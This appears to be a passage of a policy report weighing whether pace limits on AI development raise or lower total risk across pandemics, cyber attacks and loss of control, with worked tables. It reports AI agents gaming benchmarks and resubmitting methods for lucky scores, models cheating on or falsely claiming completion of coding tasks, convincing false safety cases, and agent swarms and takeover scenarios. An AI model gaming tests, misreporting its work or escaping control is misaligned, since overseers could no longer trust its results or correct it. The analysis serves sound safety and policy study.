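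The opposing case depends less on finding a cure quickly. Buterin and others point to early detection and to cleaner indoor air through ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light. Governments can also stockpile respirators, which are masks that filter out fine particles. Filters remove an airborne virus even if nobody has identified it, and stockpiled respirators are useful on the first day of an outbreak, so neither requires an AI model to design anything after an attack.

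These measures also reduce the harm from delay elsewhere, as hardening does for a computer network. If they halved the growth rate, infections that would have doubled every five days would double every ten, and they would grow eightfold instead of 64-fold during a 30-day delay.

These measures have weaknesses too. Refitting buildings takes years, stockpiles expire, and masks only work if people wear them. Clean air does little against a disease like Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, though quick public health work can be enough to contain such a disease. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* reports that Uganda confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus in May 2026 and had ended its outbreak by early September, although no licensed vaccine existed. The same virus went on to kill thousands in the DRC, so containing a disease depends on local conditions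 as well as on biology.

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a new vaccine will usually arrive after the first wave of an attack. CEPI's chief executive said that no new vaccine could be ready for the earliest phase of the Bundibugyo epidemic, even though researchers were working with a known virus and an established vaccine technology (*New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses*, 2026). But this is an argument for barriers and early detection, and it weakens the claim that defence depends on the newest AI. Of these measures, a human-pace cap could slow detection most.

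### Which stages would need an exemption

The case for an exemption from pace limits is strongest for detection. If an AI system detects a suspicious cluster of illnesses at night and has to wait 12 hours to order tests, infections that double every five days will grow by 7% in that time. An unnecessary test costs little, so health agencies could let the system order tests and alert local officials by itself. A person should still approve public warnings, since a false alarm could lead officials to close borders or cause patients who need care to leave hospitals. This exemption would also be fairly safe, because a tool that looks for clusters of illness would be of little use to an attacker.

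Design and laboratory work need a partial exemption. AI may refine a vaccine over many rounds, and a day's wait after each round could add weeks. Reviewers could approve the whole series in advance, then check again before a laboratory makes new biological material and before anyone receives a dose. Advance approval would not help if the pace limit were a release lag. Exempting design work is riskier than exempting detection, because some vaccine-design tools can also be used to cause harm.

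Sequencing, trials, manufacture and distribution mostly need no exemption, because their speed depends on samples, immune systems, factories and staff, and people already approve the important decisions. A badly drafted cap could still slow them by requiring a second approval for work that a regulator or factory manager has already reviewed. The rule should accept the existing approval when an AI system prepares a trial application or checks a vaccine batch.

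## Estimating the cost of delay in AI-assisted alignment research

A limit on AI development delays the dangerous AI systems that alignment research is meant to make safe, whereas it would not slow a virus. The delay gives alignment researchers more time, but they may get less done each month because they now rely on AI for much of their work. Whether a limit helps or hurts overall depends on which effect is larger.

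### What AI does in alignment research

Alignment researchers try to find out whether a model deceives people, seeks power or cheats on its tests, and look for ways to train it not to. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Alignment researchers also have to judge whether the combined evidence shows that a model is safe to use. AI already writes much of the code, and it can handle a whole experiment if someone has defined how to score the result.

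The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an experiment in which AI agents tried to mitigate ten known failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and the agent tried again.

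Because the researchers expected the agents to look for shortcuts, they kept one benchmark secret, rejected methods that made a model less capable, and had another AI compare each agent's code with its written description. The best method for each of the ten failures also improved scores on the secret benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents still cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

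Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave each person up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, while the people were paid $150 an hour. The comparison favored the AI, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test, some agents started from the human ideas, and they did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

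People may still matter more when nobody has built the tests yet. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how agents create new benchmarks and found that people still played a key role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The agents were also bad at finding "hacks", cases where an AI got a good score by cheating. Current agents are therefore much better at raising a score than at deciding what to measure or whether a score was earned without cheating.

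### How much faster research has become

Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole. Chan and colleagues noted in March that it was unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. The available estimates cover programmers or AI research in general, and the recent ones come mostly from Anthropic.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, and this kind of trial no longer works well. In February, METR (2026) reported that its newer trial probably underestimated the benefit because its data lacked the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most.

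Thomas Kwa of METR tried another approach in July, using Anthropic's announcement that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helped with nothing else. With those assumptions, a standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI writes wordier code than people do, the figure falls to around 2. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

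In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

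Researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which have not grown unusually fast, so the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about twelve times, but METR (2026) warns in a survey report that such answers may be too high.

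The equation from Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli used for compute caps converts these figures into research speed. If compute stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of the labour figure raised to the power of 0.55.

| Estimate | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, July 2026 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Cotra, November 2026 | 10 times | 3.5 times |
| Anthropic staff's own reports | 12 times | 3.9 times |

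Alignment research may have gained less than this. Chan and colleagues expect it to be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure and a model may hide its misbehaviour. The difference in speedup is probably smallest for failures that already have good benchmarks, like the ones Chen and colleagues chose.

### Time against labour

A calculation shows how a limit can help or hurt. One unit of safety work is what a team would finish in a month without AI. The total work done before a dangerous model arrives is the number of months until then multiplied by the team's speed in units per month. The figures in this table are invented.

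| Case | Months available | Speed | Units of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 4 times human speed | 48 |
| Uniform limit that removes AI assistance | 24 | Human speed | 24 |
| Limit with an exemption for alignment research | 24 | 3 times human speed | 72 |

Both limits double the available time, but the limit with the exemption raises the total amount of safety work by half, while the one without it cuts the total in half. Even with the exemption, the speed of safety work falls from 4 to 3 because researchers wait longer for better AI assistants.

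A limit increases the total research done if it lengthens the available time by a larger factor than it slows the work. If the time doubles, the team has to keep at least half its speed to get as much done. A shorter delay allows less slowdown. If a 75-day waiting period turned 12 months into 14, roughly the delay Lifland expects, the team would have to keep 86% of its speed.

Amodei's version of the waiting period would let alignment researchers use the new model, so they would finish 56 units. Without that exemption, they would have a model 75 days out of date. If models become twice as helpful every year, the older model is about 87% as helpful as the newest one, and they would finish 48.6 units, almost exactly as many as with no limit. If models became twice as helpful every month, they would finish only about 10.

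The uniform limit in the table is an extreme case, because only a ban on AI assistance, or a human-pace cap that delayed nearly every step, would return researchers to human speed. Limits on development leave them with the models they already have. Even the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggested, applied to safety research, would leave them with about 59% of the newest model's help if helpfulness doubled every year. To make up for the lost help, the lag would have to extend the 12 months to a little over 20.

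The starting speed matters just as much. At 1.7 times human speed, the figure implied by Kwa's estimate, a team would finish about 20 units in 12 months. Without AI, it would finish 24 units in 24 months, so the team would get more done even under the uniform limit. The break-even speed is 2 times human speed, and estimates for AI research in general range from 1.7 to 3.9.

An average speed also doesn't show which work AI cannot accelerate. Suppose AI makes half of a team's work four times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, such as arguing over what a result means. The team is only 1.6 times as fast overall and finishes about 19 units in a year. A uniform limit that doubled the available time would reduce the team's total output only if AI would otherwise quadruple the speed of more than two-thirds of the work.

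### Gan's model

Gan models similar considerations more fully, with a regulator deciding how an AI company divides its compute. At full speed, 50% goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The danger is a permanent loss of control over AI during those months.

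Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5%))

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. The first half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share only doubles it. The danger in any month is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

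Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each step towards a more capable one. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares h to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and k to the danger of each stretch climbed. A slower climb means more days on the mountain but the same number of stretches. Safety knowledge reduces both h and k.

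If H is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

If the regulator takes compute for safety research from capabilities research instead of from customers, it also slows progress. This leaves more time to learn before each step but prolongs exposure to existing models. Each percentage point moved from capabilities research extends the 18 months by about three days and reduces the total danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers would.

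Slower progress also makes customers wait for better models, so whether to take compute from customers or from capabilities research depends on what happens after the 18 months. If customers can then use the compute that capabilities research no longer needs, they lose a lot by waiting, and taking compute from them at the start does less harm. If they cannot use it, part of the compute should come from capabilities research. The answer also depends on the starting shares. Gan notes that, in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from capabilities research does less harm in either case.

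In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Spread evenly over that time, this would raise the safety share of compute from 5% to almost 15%. Nearly tripling the compute makes learning only about 36% faster because of diminishing returns. Gan therefore spends more of this compute early, when the knowledge protects against all the danger still to come and customers have less use for the compute. This plan lowers the risk, as described earlier, from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%.

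These results depend on several strong assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents it as a scenario, not an estimate. Gan chose the figure of 0.086, rather than measuring it, so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a judgment also taken from that example. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that the regulator can see and control how the company uses its compute.

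The most important assumption for judging a pace limit is that neither better AI nor the limit itself changes how productive safety research is. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another companion paper, a pause on capabilities research lets safety research continue, so the model assumes that an exemption for safety research works.

The same equations can show what happens without one. In this table, a company pauses for 12 months at the start and then continues at full speed. The first row uses Gan's assumption, and the other two extend it.

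| Safety research during the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Continues at its normal rate | 40% |
| Continues at a quarter of its normal rate | 67% |
| Stops | 76% |

With no pause, the probability is 75%. If safety research continues normally during the pause, a year of learning cuts the danger in every later month by 64%. If research stops, the pause slightly raises the risk, because people spend another year exposed to the existing models without learning anything. The middle row roughly represents a team that loses a fourfold speed-up. The pause still lowers the risk in that case, but by less than a quarter as many percentage points as when research continues normally.

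Gan finds a similar limit on the benefit of slowing capabilities research more gradually. Near the main scenario, gradual slowing lowers the risk only if safety research is at least 16% as productive as the model assumes. Below that level, the risk from longer exposure outweighs the benefit of the extra learning.

### Whether people can check the results

All these calculations treat each unit of safety work as sound. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI could produce a convincing but false case that a model is safe, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage the work.

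Some alignment research tasks are crisp, with clear criteria for success, while others are fuzzy, and experts may disagree about them. Lowering a model's score on a deception benchmark is fairly crisp. Deciding whether a low score means that a much more capable model will be honest is fuzzy, and people may make systematic errors in such judgments. Researchers can't safely settle the question by putting the model in charge of something important to see whether it betrays them.

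Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Current models are also sometimes dishonest about hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

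Errors can also be correlated. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If copies of one AI model ran all five studies and shared a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 1 in 5. Running 500 more studies with the same model would make the evidence look stronger without reducing that risk.

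Most sciences recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them. But in alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

This argument is theoretical, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that good checks can work for some problems. Their secret benchmark and code reviews made it hard for an agent to succeed without really changing the model's behaviour. But people had chosen and validated the benchmarks beforehand, and when agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. AI can also make checking easier. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which few people would accept for themselves.

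If people have to check all safety research before anyone relies on it, the speed of checking matters as much as the speed of research. The next table uses the invented example again but includes only the work people have time to check.

| Case | Units produced | Checked at 2 units a month | Checked at 1 unit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 12 months | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| Uniform limit, 24 months | 24 | 24 | 24 |
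| Limit with an exemption, 24 months | 72 | 48 | 24 |

When people can check two units a month, the uniform limit no longer does any harm, and the exemption still doubles the useful work. When they can check only one, the exemption adds no benefit, because nobody checks the extra work that AI helps produce. An exemption for alignment research is therefore worth more if companies also hire reviewers or build better tools for checking.

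### What the extra time would buy

Amodei, who expects a great deal from an extra year or two of alignment work, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Chen and colleagues' work partly supports him, since their agents made real progress on ten failures using existing models. But they did so within days, so the extra time would matter most for the fuzzy judgments, where people have to design better tests and argue about what the results mean. That is a good reason to slow down, but it doesn't show that a year or two would be enough.

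Lifland thinks nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. Bowkis and colleagues give detailed reasons for the same doubt, but they do not estimate how long the work would take, and Lifland's estimate of "many years" is a judgment.

The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, where each step depends on the one before. In that case, adding AI workers would help little. Even a uniform limit could do more good than harm if it lasted long enough, but a two-month delay would provide less than 2% of the time needed.

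A long slowdown would not by itself correct mistaken judgments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers would also need experiments that could prove them wrong, and they can run these more safely while models are too weak to do lasting damage. This favours slowing down before models become dangerous, and a compute cap does that better than a waiting period.

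A third view is that safety researchers need the newest models, so slowing development would also slow their work. Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote in *The Checklist*, a 2024 planning essay, that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stay at the frontier, so outsiders should look for other evidence. The argument covers two uses of models in safety research, as assistants and as subjects to study.

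The evidence that alignment research needs newer assistants is fairly weak. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed, and researchers could keep using it under any of the proposed limits on development. A newer model would probably produce more research, but if checking is the bottleneck, much of the extra output would have to wait to be checked. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI research to become harder to check as models improve. Delaying the newest assistant therefore sets alignment research back less than a comparison of research speed suggests.

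The need for newer models to study is harder to dismiss. Some findings carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. Besides the tests on larger versions, Chen and colleagues had agents train an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it came close to the released model's alignment scores on the ten failures. But people already knew how to measure those failures. Some dangers may appear only in more capable models, or when hundreds of agents work together as they did in July, and researchers cannot study a failure that no existing model shows. A limit would delay both the discovery of such failures and the harm they could do.

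Safety researchers could avoid part of this problem if a developer trained a new model and let them study it before anyone used it for capabilities research. A waiting period like Amodei's allows this, but a cap on training compute or a full pause would delay the new model or prevent it from being trained. Outside researchers would also need access, because a company checking its own model has a stake in the result.

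Companies could settle some of the dispute by measuring how much AI helps their safety teams. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking its effect on safety and capabilities research separately, starting with staff surveys and standard tests. Surveys alone would probably exaggerate the speed-up, so companies would also need to record how much of the new safety work people checked and how often they found it wrong.

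## Judging whether a uniform limit lowers or raises total risk

A uniform limit lowers total risk if it prevents more harm than it adds by slowing defenders. Each harm in the calculation is an expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do:

net change in harm = harm added in each defensive use − harm averted on the target risk

A negative result means that total risk falls. If the limit is meant to prevent loss of control over AI, slower alignment research belongs in the second term, the "harm averted", because it changes the probability of the same disaster. If the limit slows that research enough, this term can be negative.

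Most of the inputs are uncertain, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with a low and a high value for each and see whether the result changes sign.

### Counting each attack once

Suppose 100 attacks occur each year and 10% succeed. A limit prevents 40 of them but slows defenders, so 15% of the remaining 60 succeed. The number of successful attacks falls from ten to nine.

The five-point rise in the success rate applies only to attacks that still take place. A careless analyst could apply it to all 100 attacks, including the 40 that the limit prevents, and get the opposite answer from the same figures. The higher rate would then seem to add five successes, while preventing 40 attacks avoids only four, so the limit would seem to cause one more.

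The effects of slow repairs and slow responses can overlap too. Suppose slow repairs raise the share of 1,000 attackers who get in from 20% to 30%, and slow responses raise the share of intruders who then do damage from 50% to 75%. Damaging attacks rise from 100 to 225, an increase of 125. Prompt repairs alone would have prevented 75 of the 225, and so would prompt responses alone. Adding these figures gives 150, which counts 25 attacks twice. Calculating the whole sequence once with the limit and once without it is safer than adding separate estimates.

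A swarm of runaway agents that breaks into networks is both a cyber attack and a loss of control. Here it counts only as loss of control, so that its risk isn't added to the total twice.

### How many attacks a limit must prevent

If a limit raises the success rate of attacks from p₀ to p₁, cyber harm falls only if the limit prevents a share of attacks greater than

1 − p₀/p₁

If the rate rises from 10% to 15%, the limit must prevent more than a third of attacks.

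| Success rate under the limit (10% without it) | Share of attacks the limit must prevent |
|---|---|
| 11% | 9% |
| 12% | 17% |
| 15% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |

The increase depends on how much defenders would otherwise automate. The NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, says in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. Where people already approve each response, the first row may be more accurate than the third.

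A limit can prevent an attack only if the attacker obeys it or depends on a supplier that does. Martin quotes the NCSC's finding that attackers combine hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open (or open-weight) models run on the attacker's own computers, so no supplier can slow them down. The same is true of a closed model once someone has stolen its weights.

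Resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models that still run on the developer's computers, so a limit on the developer affects the resellers' customers. But a criminal can get around such a limit by approving every action an agent proposes, or by spreading the work over many accounts to stay under a quota.

The next table shows how a human-pace cap might affect 1,000 attacks. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has published the real shares.

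| What the attackers use | Attacks | Attacks the cap prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools without AI agents | 400 | 0 |
| Downloaded or stolen models | 300 | 0 |
| Closed models through resellers | 200 | 100 |
| Closed models through their own accounts | 100 | 100 |

The cap prevents 200 attacks. If 15% of the other 800 succeed, there are 120 successful attacks instead of 100, and cyber harm rises by a fifth. Even a cap that prevented all 300 attacks with closed models would leave 105 successes, so with this mix of attackers, any cap that raises the success rate to 15% will increase cyber harm.

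Some attackers would also switch to downloaded models. If that halved the number of attacks prevented, 135 would succeed. The increase would be smaller if downloaded models were worse at hacking, as the British and American test of Kimi K3 suggests.

### Adding outbreaks and loss of control

A cap that raises cyber harm can still lower total risk. Suppose cyber attacks cost $100 billion a year and the cap raises that by 20%, or $20 billion. Suppose it also delays vaccine design by two days in a pandemic as bad as Covid-19. If such a pandemic has a 3% chance of occurring each year and each day of delay causes 36,000 deaths, the cap causes about 2,200 expected deaths a year. If the regulator values a life at $10 million, that adds about $22 billion. The cap would then lower total risk only if it prevented more than about $42 billion a year in other harm.

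If the swarm that Amodei fears would do $300 billion in damage and the cap lowers its yearly chance from 10% to 2%, the cap averts $24 billion in expected harm a year. In this example, the cap still raises total risk, with a net increase in expected harm of about $18 billion a year.

That sum leaves out the risk of a permanent loss of control that kills everyone. At $10 million a life, lowering the probability of eight billion deaths by one in four million would outweigh the $18 billion, but raising it by the same amount would double the net harm. Both are possible, because a limit gives people more time to learn how to control AI but may slow that learning. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so a regulator has to judge from how the limit works whether it is more likely to help or hinder efforts to keep AI under control.

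A limit may also change the probability only slightly. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their 15% compute cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

Enforcing a limit can create a danger of similar size. The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by a specialist who advised the US government on chip export controls, warns that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute could establish a permanent authoritarian society. Strict control of AI chips would be more intrusive than control of uranium, which its supporters cite as a comparison. A government can control uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, whereas chips have countless legitimate uses. The author spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous uses without invading users' privacy and concluded that there probably isn't one. This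 objection applies mainly to worldwide control of chips. Auditing how a few large companies use their compute would give the enforcer much less power, and the author accepts some export controls and checks on customers.

### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

A regulator that is unsure about these inputs can adjust a limit as it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that is scaling up a technology without knowing whether it will be beneficial or harmful.

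A company can learn about its technology's effects by expanding it, because a larger system reveals effects that a smaller one does not, or by waiting, because some effects take time to appear even if the technology stays the same size. Expanding is dangerous because the company cannot undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. The company is also too eager to expand, because it receives an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. It may also know more than the government does.

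Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each period. The company may expand up to that maximum untaxed, but not beyond it. The government sets each new maximum based on what both kinds of learning have revealed, and can leave it unchanged if the news is bad.

Their first theorem is that this rule gives society the best possible guarantee. Whatever the company privately learns, and however eager it is, society does at least as well as if the government had controlled the technology directly with its own information. This holds because a company that stays below the limit must see some advantage in waiting, and if even an overeager company prefers to wait, waiting is good for society too.

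The second theorem shows that, among the rules that offer this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the government would never have reason to replace partway through. Under other rules, a company might time its expansion to influence the next change in policy. The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.

These results favour letting regulators lengthen or shorten a waiting period rather than fixing its length. They don't show how strict a limit should be, or that AI needs one now. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, that AI might still be some distance from warranting any policy action.

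The model also has no attackers or rival companies, so if the company stops expanding, society loses only the benefits of further expansion. But a hospital whose defences stop improving can become less safe, because attackers keep getting better.

### When the limit slows mitigation

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider technology that people can make safer while they wait, for example through AI safety research. They assume harms are no easier to mitigate at a larger scale than at a smaller one. Slower expansion then has a second benefit, and both theorems still hold.

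A uniform limit on AI could make mitigations harder to find, because researchers use AI to find them. If a smaller or older model slows their work, the chance of finding a mitigation each month falls as the technology's scale falls, rather than rising as assumed. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems do not cover this case.

Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each month of finding a way to prevent a certain harm. Over 12 months, their chance of success is 46%. If a limit extends the time to 24 months without slowing their work, the chance rises to 71%. If the limit also cuts the monthly chance to 2%, their chance of success over 24 months is 38%, which is lower than with no limit. The limit improves their chance of success only if the monthly chance stays above about 2.5%. A regulator would need to check which case applies before using the theorems to justify a limit.

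### How a weak rule can backfire

Companies may respond to a rule by doing less of something they had been doing voluntarily. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare. Both spend money on safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

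In the simplest version, each company would add 0.25 units of safety without any rule, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.4 units, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist does only what the law requires, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases where both companies would have invested in safety anyway, some weak rule of this kind backfires. A rule that binds only the developer cannot backfire in this way. Rules for both companies can make both better off, because each can then invest more without worrying that the other will do less. In the simple version, their combined profit is highest when the developer must reach 0.5 units and the finished product must reach 1.

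The model concerns minimum safety standards, so it applies to pace limits only by analogy. A human-pace cap that bound hospitals but not AI developers might lead developers to spend less on preventing dangerous actions, since hospital staff would have to review those actions anyway. The result could be worse than in the model, where the specialist always meets the standard, because a tired reviewer may miss the mistakes that the developer no longer prevents. A regulator could reduce this risk by also requiring developers to show how often their agents propose harmful actions.

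### Rivals who do not slow down

A limit may bind one company or country while its rivals continue. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose years of work without making the world safer.

But rivals do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking companies that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. If outrunning safety research is dangerous enough, pacing is a stable outcome and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do.

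*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a leading country and a trailing one. Each has one threshold of expected harm above which it will pause if its rival does, and another above which it will pause even if its rival races. The paper uses a 15% estimate of the risk of catastrophe but warns that the studies behind it are very uncertain. Even governments that believe the risk is this high may not act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

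Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates what happens when only the leading country slows down. The follower starts six months behind and makes most of its early progress by picking up the leader's ideas. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country. In the middle column, the danger ends when the first country develops AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the last column, it continues until both have done so.

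| What the leading country does | Danger ends with the first country | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Slows down to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Makes its researchers use an older model | 87% | 97% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capabilities research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
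| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |

The risk ceiling and the older-model rule would each lower the risk if the leader had no rival. Both slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. This timing is an advantage of a lag when there is no rival, but with a rival it raises the risk in the middle column because the follower catches up and two countries have very dangerous models at the same time. A compute limit spreads the delay more evenly.

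A year's pause helps much more if the freed compute goes to safety research. In that case it lowers the probability by 51 percentage points, compared with only nine if all the compute goes to customers.

The last column is closer to the pessimism of *Who Can Say No?*, since even the best pause lowers the risk by only five points. Choosing between the two columns depends on a guess about whether the first country to finish could protect everyone from the second. Gan's 80% also comes from an illustrative scenario, so the ranking of policies is more useful than the percentages.

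An agreement between the two countries would avoid a rival catching up. If both paused for two years and continued safety research, the probability in the middle column would fall to 7%. But both would keep building data centres during the pause, so the time a follower would need to catch up by breaking the agreement would fall from 12 months on the first day to less than six after two years. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to stay in the agreement for about 19 months, or about 25 if they also do the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it.

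### Slower attackers and the cost of pacing

A limit on AI development can slow even attackers who ignore it. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. Criminals who download Chinese models would therefore wait longer for better tools.

A limit that delays new models can prevent enough attacks to offset a slower defence. Suppose the next generation of models would raise the number of attacks in a year from 100 to 150. Keeping those models from attackers for that year would prevent 50 attacks. If the slower defence raised the share of attacks that succeed from 10% to 15%, 15 attacks would succeed with or without the limit. The benefit ends when attackers get the models. A human-pace cap provides no such benefit, because it doesn't slow the development of new models.

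In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow its AI research without losing to China. He estimates that the country has nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers this advantage more important than its research lead of a few months. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The US company could therefore match Chinese research speed with part of its compute and spend the rest on safety and security. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, it would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI.

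Parrack adds that developers might lose little by slowing down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and careful work might avoid such setbacks. Extra time would also let US companies protect their models from spies, who could otherwise erase much of the country's lead overnight.

Parrack's argument supports limits on research that leave companies free to run existing models. It gives much less support to a uniform human-pace cap. He expects the United States to be able to field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, but under such a cap the defenders would have to wait for approval.

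The size and value of the US compute advantage are also in dispute. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven to one, which is still a large advantage. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company. It judges that China could match a US training run of about 100,000 chips and possibly keep up with runs several times as large. But it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, which would make China's shortage harder to overcome.

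The harm from losing the lead is also uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not by itself give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

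### Which inputs change the verdict

The final table returns to the uniform human-pace cap that raised expected harm by $18 billion a year. Each row changes only one input, and the figures in brackets are the new net change in harm.

| Uncertain input | Main example | Total risk falls | Total risk rises further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attacks under the cap | 15% | 12% (−$6 billion) | 20% (+$58 billion) |
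| Share of attacks the cap prevents | 20% | 40% (−$12 billion) | 5% (+$40 billion) |
| Delay to vaccine design | 2 days | None (−$4 billion) | 20 days (+$212 billion) |
| Damage from a swarm | $300 billion | $600 billion (−$6 billion) | $100 billion (+$34 billion) |
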